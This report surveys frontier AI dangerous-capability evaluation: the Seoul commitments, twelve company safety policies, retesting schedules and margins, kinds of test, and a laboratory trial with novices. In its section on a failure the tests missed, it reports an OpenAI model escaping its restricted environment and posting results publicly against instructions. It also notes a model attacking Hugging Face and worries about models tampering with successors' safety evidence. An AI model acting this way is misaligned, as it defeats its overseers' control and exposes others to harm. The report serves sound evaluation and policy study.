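# Ongoing evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities: what the industry commitment requires and how it keeps pace with frontier models

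## What capability evaluation is and what companies have promised

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable severe harm, regardless of whether it is inclined to do so. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A typical question is whether a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Since 2023, a dozen developers have published policies on such testing. Twenty companies have also signed a shared commitment, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to assess their models for severe risks and hold back any model whose risks they cannot keep within bounds.

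How severe is "severe"? Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, had in mind tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on a similar scale. California's Senate Bill 53, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sets the bar much lower, at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

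### One task, tested four ways

A dangerous-capability evaluation can look much like other tests. For example, a tester might build a copy of a company's computer network, give a model a command line on one office machine, and put a customer database several machines away, behind the usual defences.

In an ordinary benchmark, this exercise would be one task among many. The tester would run each model on the whole set and publish the percentage of tasks it completed, so that people could compare models. That percentage doesn't show whether a model that scores 60% is dangerous, and nobody has promised to do anything at 60%. A benchmark becomes a safety test when a decision depends on the score. Developers do use public benchmarks in their safety work, and METR notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely on them heavily.

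In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the tester uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the software tools an attacker could obtain, and compares the results with a level of ability the developer wrote down beforehand. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes the purpose as finding out whether a model has any of the capabilities specified in advance and informing what the company does next. One of OpenAI's levels is a model that automates whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Breaking into a badly defended network is poor evidence of that ability, so the quality of the defences on the copied network matters a good deal.

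A test of safeguards uses the same target, but the tester works with the model as a customer would get it, including its training to refuse, its filters and its monitoring. The tester poses as a criminal who wants help with the break-in. If every attempt fails, the safeguards have held, though the underlying model may still be able to carry out the break-in.

A propensity test checks whether a model tends to do something harmful, such as breaking into a system, when nobody has asked it to. The tester might ask the model for a sales summary, leave an administrator's password where the model will come across it, and watch whether the model uses it to get into the database. *PropensityBench* (2025) is a collection of propensity tests in several domains, including cybersecurity.

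Shevlane and colleagues distinguished only between what a model can do and what it tends to do. They counted resistance to malicious users as a tendency, along with power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Companies have since treated safeguards separately. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies each provide for one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

Evaluators usually test whether a model can do something dangerous before testing whether it would. One clear success shows that the model has the capability, but no number of well-behaved responses can show that it would never use it, because its good conduct would have to hold in every setting it might meet. Shevlane and colleagues expected this assurance to be the hardest to get. As a cautious rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming*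 that someone misuses it or that the model acts harmfully on its own. The developer then has to point to safeguards and the model's good inclinations as reasons to think it is safe to release.

The rule can overstate the danger. Someone with expert instructions for a weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, and Meta reserves the right to consider these barriers when it judges a result. But a developer that starts from the opposite assumption is relying on filters that outsiders have often bypassed. Of the four, only the capability test shows what harm could follow if they do.

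### From a feared harm to a decision

The promise is conditional, and people in the field often call it an if-then commitment. It begins with a threat model, which describes how a model's ability could lead to severe harm, including the actor, the means and the obstacle that the model removes. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger protection. Google DeepMind says its staff identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then define the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Tests show whether a model is near the threshold. If the model crosses it, the company has promised to apply safeguards, and to halt if it cannot provide adequate ones.

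Amazon's policy, for example, covers the threat of malicious people using a model to compromise computer systems. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it helps a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of hacking, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The help counts only if it goes beyond what public research and tools such as internet search already offer. When an evaluation shows that a model has crossed the threshold, the development team has to apply safeguards.

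OpenAI uses two capability levels in each domain. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans a release, because an unreleased model can still be stolen. In cybersecurity, the Critical level includes developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, also distinguishes between deployment and development. It restricts deployment if it cannot protect the deployed model well enough, and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot secure the model against theft.

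The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, reports that in the first half of 2026 AI systems crossed thresholds that the companies themselves judged too consequential for release without robust restrictions. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the capability test has served most of its purpose in that domain, and the case for releasing the model rests on the tests of safeguards and inclination.

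Every step in the chain can go wrong. The company may not have anticipated how a harm could occur, or its threshold may be too vague to test against. Magic's cyber threshold is at least a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert attacker of discovering new zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), which a tester could at least try to estimate. G42's is automated operations that could cause "critical damage", and two honest testers could easily disagree about what qualifies.

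Success on a test also proves that a model has an ability, while failure may only mean that the testers did not draw it out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most evaluations therefore tend to underestimate the worst case, and established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about it. When a company reports that a model is below a threshold, it means that the company's tests did not find the capability, and the report's value depends on how thorough those tests were.

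### From a research paper to the Seoul commitments

The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues had twenty-one authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its surroundings and run copies of itself). Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models for early warning signs before a big training run, test at regular intervals during the run, test again before deployment, and keep testing afterwards, since users find new applications and developers update their models. They thought even purely internal use could call for a test beforehand. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

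That same year, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a published document in which a company explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared these three policies, which were still the only detailed ones available.

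By then many more companies had promised to write one. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

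The signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training" (AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The promise to assess before deployment is firm, but each company can decide when it is appropriate to assess before and during training. The text does not say how often assessments should be repeated, and it has no separate clause on models already in use, which are covered only by the general reference to the life cycle.

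Strictly speaking, the signatories promised risk assessments, not capability tests. The assessments "should consider" a model's capabilities, its context and the strength of its safeguards, and should include the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Companies may define their thresholds by capability, by estimated risk, or in other ways, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached them. Most of the policies that followed defined them by capability. Companies also promise to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold, which is hard to do without testing more than once.

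The strongest commitment is that a signatory will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. The only deadline was for the policy, which every signatory was to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

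### What the twelve policies contain

Twelve companies have done so, all Seoul signatories. METR compared their policies in December 2025 and recorded which of nine elements each contained.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
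| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance in tests) | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The elements that every company included are mostly about what it will do around a model, and the missing ones are about testing. Elicitation, without which a reassuring test result means little, is missing most often.

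The table also does not show how strong each commitment is. Nvidia is counted among the eight companies that commit to halting development because it refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", while Microsoft commits to pausing both development and deployment until it can deal with the risk. xAI is counted among the nine with capability thresholds, but the numerical limits that METR quotes from its policy do not measure capability, so a model with dangerous capabilities could meet them. One requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which tests its safeguards. Another requires it to lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty under pressure, which tests its inclination to lie.

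The companies agree more closely on which dangers to address. METR names three threat models as the most common: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other danger. In its table, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons in some form (all but Cohere's), and eleven cover cyberattack or malicious software (all but Naver's). Anthropic's 2025 policy, however, listed cyber operations only as a subject for investigation and did not yet set a threshold. Only six policies include automated AI research as a threat model. The policies differ more on other threats. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, Magic adds a model's ability to keep itself running and multiply, and Cohere is more concerned with everyday harms such as discriminatory outputs.

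The number of companies with a published safety framework seems to have stayed at twelve. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put it at "at least 12" in a November 2025 update, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), revised in March 2026, still covered twelve. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the industry commitment at Seoul.

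That leaves eight signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats all eight, including every Chinese company that signed, as having failed to honour the commitment. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists only six as having published nothing. It separates out IBM, which has summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

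The contents of the policies have changed more than the number of policies. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4 first. Several companies rewrote their policies in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, so the table's rows on halting are best read as a record of late 2025. Meanwhile, outside pressure has pushed toward stronger commitments. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by Chinese researchers, calls for dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

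For a company that means to keep the promise, the work comes in eight parts:

- schedule: decide when to test a model, and what sets off another round
- test: turn each feared harm into tasks whose results bear on a threshold
- elicit: get the model to perform as well as a determined attacker could make it perform
- verify: check that the model has not cheated or held back
- renew: replace the tests that models outgrow
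- assign: settle who does the testing, and with what access
- report: publish what the tests found
- account: give outsiders the means to judge whether the company did as it promised

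## Why testing has to be repeated, and how often

A capability test measures one version of a model with one set of tools. The developer may later train the model further, connect it to new software, use it inside the company, or offer it to new kinds of customers. Any of these changes can make the result out of date, and the next model will need its own test. A company that intends to keep its commitment to ongoing evaluation therefore needs a rule for when to test again. Companies have chosen quite different rules, and some of these rules let a model change a great deal between tests.

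### How a result goes out of date

New models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, and in some fields capabilities improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, rates cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it found the newest models ahead of that trend. It also estimated that on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, the length of task models could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months.

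OpenAI's classifications have moved quickly too. In February 2026 it treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed that classification in September, seven months after the first High. The seven months are only a rough measure of progress, because OpenAI assigned the High label as a precaution and GPT-5.3-Codex may not quite have reached that level. Even so, the models advanced faster than OpenAI updated its policy. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to publish another update before any of its models became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the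 company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come near the threshold.

A model can also improve after its main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways to do this, including web search and other tools, better prompts, scaffolds (software that lets a model work in repeated steps) and further training on selected data. They expressed each gain as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. If a search tool helps a model as much as training it with five times the computation, the gain is fivefold. Most of the techniques gave more than a fivefold gain, and some more than twentyfold, while further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. These figures are old and come from particular benchmarks, so they can't be multiplied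 together or applied directly to a current model. They do show that a developer, or someone who steals the model, can make it much more capable after it has passed its tests.

For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the abilities found in any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later achieve with the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required its testers to leave a margin in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose) in the months after the test. Anthropic conceded that these later gains in ability were very difficult to estimate.

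The danger can also begin well before a model reaches the public. Apart from the risk of theft, employees may rely on a model for months before customers see it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model, and its researchers were already using the stronger one heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the worry that a model used this way inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent that.

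The Astra case shows that earlier testing can lead a developer to pause work on a model. On 7 August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI paused its own work with Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Also on hold was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. By late September, the company thought that training itself needed a formal justification. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Outside assessors are also moving to the training stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest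 reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training.

A company may change how people can use a model without changing the model itself, for example by letting customers fine-tune it, adding significant new features, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI requires a new assessment when such a change means that its existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Publishing the weights is the hardest case because anyone can then train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't take the model back if a later test goes badly. The test before such a release therefore has to allow for everything outsiders might do with the model afterwards.

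### A failure that the tests did not catch

In 2026, OpenAI found that its existing checks had missed some of the behaviour of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this behaviour appeared after the model had passed through those checks and was in limited, monitored use by staff. Earlier models tended to stop and report back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. On one occasion it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results publicly, although its instructions were to share them only within the company.

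OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity and restored limited access. When it published its account on 20 July, several weeks after access had resumed, it had seen no further serious circumvention.

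The episode matters for capability testing, even though most of what went wrong was a matter of the model's inclination, which capability tests aren't designed to measure. Earlier models had faced the same restriction and found no way around it, partly because they gave up sooner. A model that would have succeeded with another hour will likewise fail a test that allows only a short attempt. When developers train models to work for longer, they have to lengthen the tests too, and they can't rely on old results for the new models.

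The account comes only from OpenAI, which gives no count of the failures, and no outsider has checked the severity ratings. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited use, watch the model closely and be ready to withdraw it. That seems right, but even limited internal use is risky if the model can reach the outside world. That same summer, an OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task.

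### What companies and laws require

The table lists six companies' rules. The entries for Microsoft, Naver, Google DeepMind and Amazon describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Policy | What sets off a new assessment | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, now superseded) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model | Six months |
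| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A regular Risk Report, with a separate analysis for a significantly more capable release or a significantly riskier internal model | Three to six months between reports |
| Microsoft | Stages of training, deployment, and then a regular check for later improvements | Six months |
| Naver | A quarterly check, or an earlier one if performance rises sixfold | Three months |
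| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model for release, an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier, a significant change in access, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update | None |
| Amazon | A new frontier model, or a major update that could meaningfully raise a released model's capabilities | None |

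Anthropic's 2025 policy used "effective compute" to summarize a model's progress in a single number. If a company trains a new model with twice the computation of the old one and methods that are twice as efficient, the new model should perform about as well as the old one would have with four times the computation, so its effective compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate this from performance on data related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. A model counted as "notably more capable" after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in methods of drawing out its abilities. Either one required a full assessment, which Anthropic hoped to finish within about a month. A model that met neither condition did not need a full assessment, though the executive in charge of the policy could still order one.

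Anthropic removed these numerical triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under section 3.1 of version 3.4, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model in public use and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Such internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind.

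The new rules cover more internal use than the old ones did, but they set deadlines for reports and none for the tests behind them. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but section 3.1 doesn't limit how old those results can be. The 30 days also begin only when Anthropic has made its determination, so if the company is slow to notice that a model has become more dangerous, the report is due later.

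Google DeepMind has made a similar change. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, it aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The later version refers instead to "meaningful new capabilities", which leaves more to the company's judgement. Microsoft's and Naver's commitments are easier for outsiders to check because each specifies an interval in months.

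OpenAI sets no fixed schedule for testing, but the scope of its testing is broad. It can assess a checkpoint (a saved version of a model partway through development) if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and includes alignment tests at the internal deployment stage.

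The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines several kinds of trigger. Under Measure 1.2, signatories carry out lighter evaluations at points they have defined beforehand, for example by time, training computation, stage of development or level of user access. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the Model Report they submit to the EU's AI Office when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. They must also provide updates at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed since the last report or a more capable successor will reach the market within a month.

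The exception for unchanged models is a weakness because the improvements that Davidson, Denain and colleagues described can come from better tools and better ways of using a model, without changing the model itself. If a developer learns of such an advance, the duty to update when the safety case is undermined may still apply, but the six-month deadline does not.

California's Senate Bill 53 focuses more on what happens before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. This schedule covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it without running new tests each quarter. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices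 fit the Californian law and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

### How far a model can move between tests

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows between two tests by a factor of 2^(interval ÷ doubling time). With tests six months apart and a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

The table applies this to several estimates of how quickly time horizons double. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates, including AISI's, are about four months. The eight-month figure is AISI's 2025 estimate for cyber tasks.

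| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 196 days | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

A developer can use these numbers to work out how large a safety margin it needs below a threshold. Suppose it considers a model dangerous once it can complete eight-hour tasks, and abilities are doubling every four months. If it tests every six months, a model that manages tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes today could reach eight hours just as the next test begins. If a model scores above that level, the developer should test sooner or start strengthening its safeguards now. With a three-month interval, the cut-off rises to about 4 hours 45 minutes. If the doubling time is instead 89 days, the cut-off for a six-month interval falls to a little under two hours.

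These are minimum margins, because the next assessment also takes time. If it lasts a month, as Anthropic hoped in 2025, the model has seven months to grow, which makes the growth 3.4-fold and the cut-off about 2 hours 20 minutes. The developer also has to allow for the time needed to build safeguards and the chance that its testers missed part of what the model could do.

The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that task length is a good measure of danger, but neither assumption is certain. METR considers its measurements unreliable for the longest tasks, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden jump in capability could exceed any of these margins before the next test.

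Anthropic has tried to set a margin of this kind, with limited success. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling. In an October 2024 entry on its updates page, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under that policy and acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The 2025 policy asked only for informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next full round of tests. But it sensibly allowed for more caution if a model was only just below a threshold. The executive in charge could then allow less than the usual fourfold rise in effective compute before stronger safeguards were in place.

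The same arithmetic shows how a compute trigger compares with a calendar trigger. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It then rises fourfold in about six months, so Anthropic's two old triggers would have been reached at about the same time. In version 3.4, Anthropic uses threefold annual growth in each factor as an illustration, or ninefold overall. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the calendar trigger would come first. If automated research doubled the pace, as Anthropic considers possible, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and rise fourfold in less than four months.

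### Dates, computation or capability

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a fixed testing schedule. A schedule also catches gradual improvements that would each seem too small to justify a new test. But it doesn't adjust to how fast models are improving. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement capability is Critical when an AI system speeds up research so much that a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes about four weeks, and that pace lasts for several months. At that pace, a company that tested every six months would test only about one generation in six.

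A trigger based on training computation adjusts to the pace of development, and a developer can plan for it before a run starts. But it depends on the assumption that progress comes mainly from training, and the techniques in the 2023 survey needed very little training computation. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning had let it produce better models with less additional training than before, and so release them more often. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists six releases for which it had published safety findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a span of less than ten months. Anthropic added its six-month rule because it had no good way to convert improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning into effective compute. A measure that combines several fields could also rise only a little while the model becomes much better at one dangerous task.

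Capability triggers are the most closely tied to the purpose of testing, which is to find out what a model can do. But a developer can't know that a model has gained a meaningful new capability until it has tested the model. It also has to decide what counts as meaningful, often while a release is waiting on the answer. Because these triggers depend on the developer noticing a change, they are weakest when models are changing fastest. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on an amended stock-market filing, Anthropic admitted that it had not always immediately recognised a marked acceleration in its model development and might not recognise a future one in time.

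A developer probably needs all three triggers (computation, date and performance), and to test when the first is reached. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined computation with a date, and Naver combines a date with performance. Changes in access, such as permission to fine-tune, are simpler to handle because the company makes them itself and can test beforehand. If abilities are doubling every four months, a maximum of six months between tests looks too long unless the last result was far below the threshold.

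### The cost of testing often

Frequent testing takes expert time, and the most informative tests are slow. A study in a biology laboratory or a serious attempt by skilled hackers can't be repeated for every checkpoint. Haste can also make the results worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Some evaluations in that period had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.

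The objection is a good reason not to run the *full* set of tests every few weeks. Anthropic, in 2025, and OpenAI both answered it by splitting the work into two stages. The developer frequently runs automated tests that need few resources, and does a full assessment when the results change.

In OpenAI's version, every model the policy covers goes through a set of automated tests before deployment. For each test, the company has chosen in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below those levels, the group may decide that no more testing is needed. If they are higher, or hard to interpret, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include work by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations. Anthropic's preliminary assessment had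 a similar purpose, but it compared the new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

This arrangement can greatly reduce the margin a developer needs. With the same four-month doubling time and a monthly automated check, the ability grows by about a fifth between checks. If a full assessment then takes another month, the ability will have grown about 1.4-fold by the time the company has its answer, compared with 2.8-fold between two tests six months apart. The company can therefore let a model come closer to a threshold before it has to act, and its experts can spend their time on the models that have changed.

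All of this depends on the automated tests measuring the right thing. OpenAI's long-running model got past evaluations meant for models that worked for shorter periods, and running the same evaluations every day would not have helped. The 2025 framework provides for periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests are still sound, but it sets no interval for them. A fixed date would be most useful here, because it would bring in the experts even when every automated score looked reassuring.

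Monitoring a model in use can catch some of what the tests miss. But the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. It also detects a dangerous action only after the model has begun it, so a developer that relies on monitoring between tests has to be able to stop the model quickly.

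## Turning a feared harm into a test

A testing schedule only helps if the tests are relevant to the harm the developer fears. Testers can't start an epidemic to see whether a model would help someone cause one, so they use safer tasks that stand in for parts of the harm and draw conclusions from the results. Those conclusions depend heavily on which tasks they choose and how they decided beforehand to interpret the scores.

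### From the harm to a cut-off score

Evaluators start with the threat model because the attackers it describes determine what kind of test is needed. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it lets a well-funded team with recent PhDs from leading programmes develop a new kind of weapon, which would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

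The lower threshold concerns amateurs who lack basic skills, so a laboratory trial with students would be a useful test for it. The trial would be nearly useless for the higher threshold, which concerns a team that lacks a rare expert.

The developer also has to choose what to compare the model's help with. For the expert team, Anthropic suggests using as a baseline a world where the best available AI models are from 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could look harmless next to the one before it.

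Suppose a developer fears that a criminal with little technical skill could buy one employee's password and use a model to steal the company's customer records. Getting from the employee's computer to the database takes many steps that the criminal lacks the expertise to carry out. The developer sets its threshold as the ability to complete all of those steps without human help against ordinary company defences. It then builds a replica of a company network with those defences and directs the model to attack it.

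The copy will differ from a real company's network, and if it has no security staff, it will be easier to attack. A model that fails there despite a serious effort to get its best performance would probably fail against a real company too, but a success doesn't show whether it could attack one. If the task is harder than the real crime, a success is alarming but a failure proves little. A developer that wants to rule out an ability should therefore choose tasks that are easier than the real crime.

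Before running the test, the developer writes down which results would rule the ability out and which would call for deeper study. In this example, a long string of complete failures might rule it out, while a single success, or an attempt that gets most of the way, would call for deeper study. Setting these cut-offs early is important because, with a release waiting, staff can usually find reasons to dismiss an awkward result.

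In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its requirement for prespecified tests and instead asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Those are good reasons to keep changing the tests, but a team can still write down its cut-offs the day before it runs a new one. If it doesn't, nobody can later tell whether it changed them after seeing the results.

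### Four kinds of test

The table runs from the cheapest kind of test to the most expensive.

| Kind of test | What happens | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers questions written by experts | The model has the knowledge | Whether anyone could put it to use |
| Automated agent task | The model uses software tools on one self-contained problem, and a program checks the result | The model has that skill | Whether it can combine skills in a long operation |
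| Simulated network | The model attacks a copy of an organisation's systems, from first foothold to final goal | The model can carry out a whole attack on systems like these | Whether it would succeed against active defenders |
| Trial with participants | People attempt practical tasks, some with the model and some without | The model helps people like these | Whether newer models or more skilled users would do better |

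Some tests take far more computation or time than others. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task when it measures trends on self-contained cyber problems, and up to 100 million for one attack on a simulated network. A trial with participants can occupy a laboratory for months, but only this kind of test directly measures how much a model improves what a person can do.

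### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to teach themselves the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the then-current large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet but no LLMs. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using the models.

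Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that the models helped people finish. But it didn't rule out that they helped, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

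The interval is wide because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three, and a tripling about one time in four.

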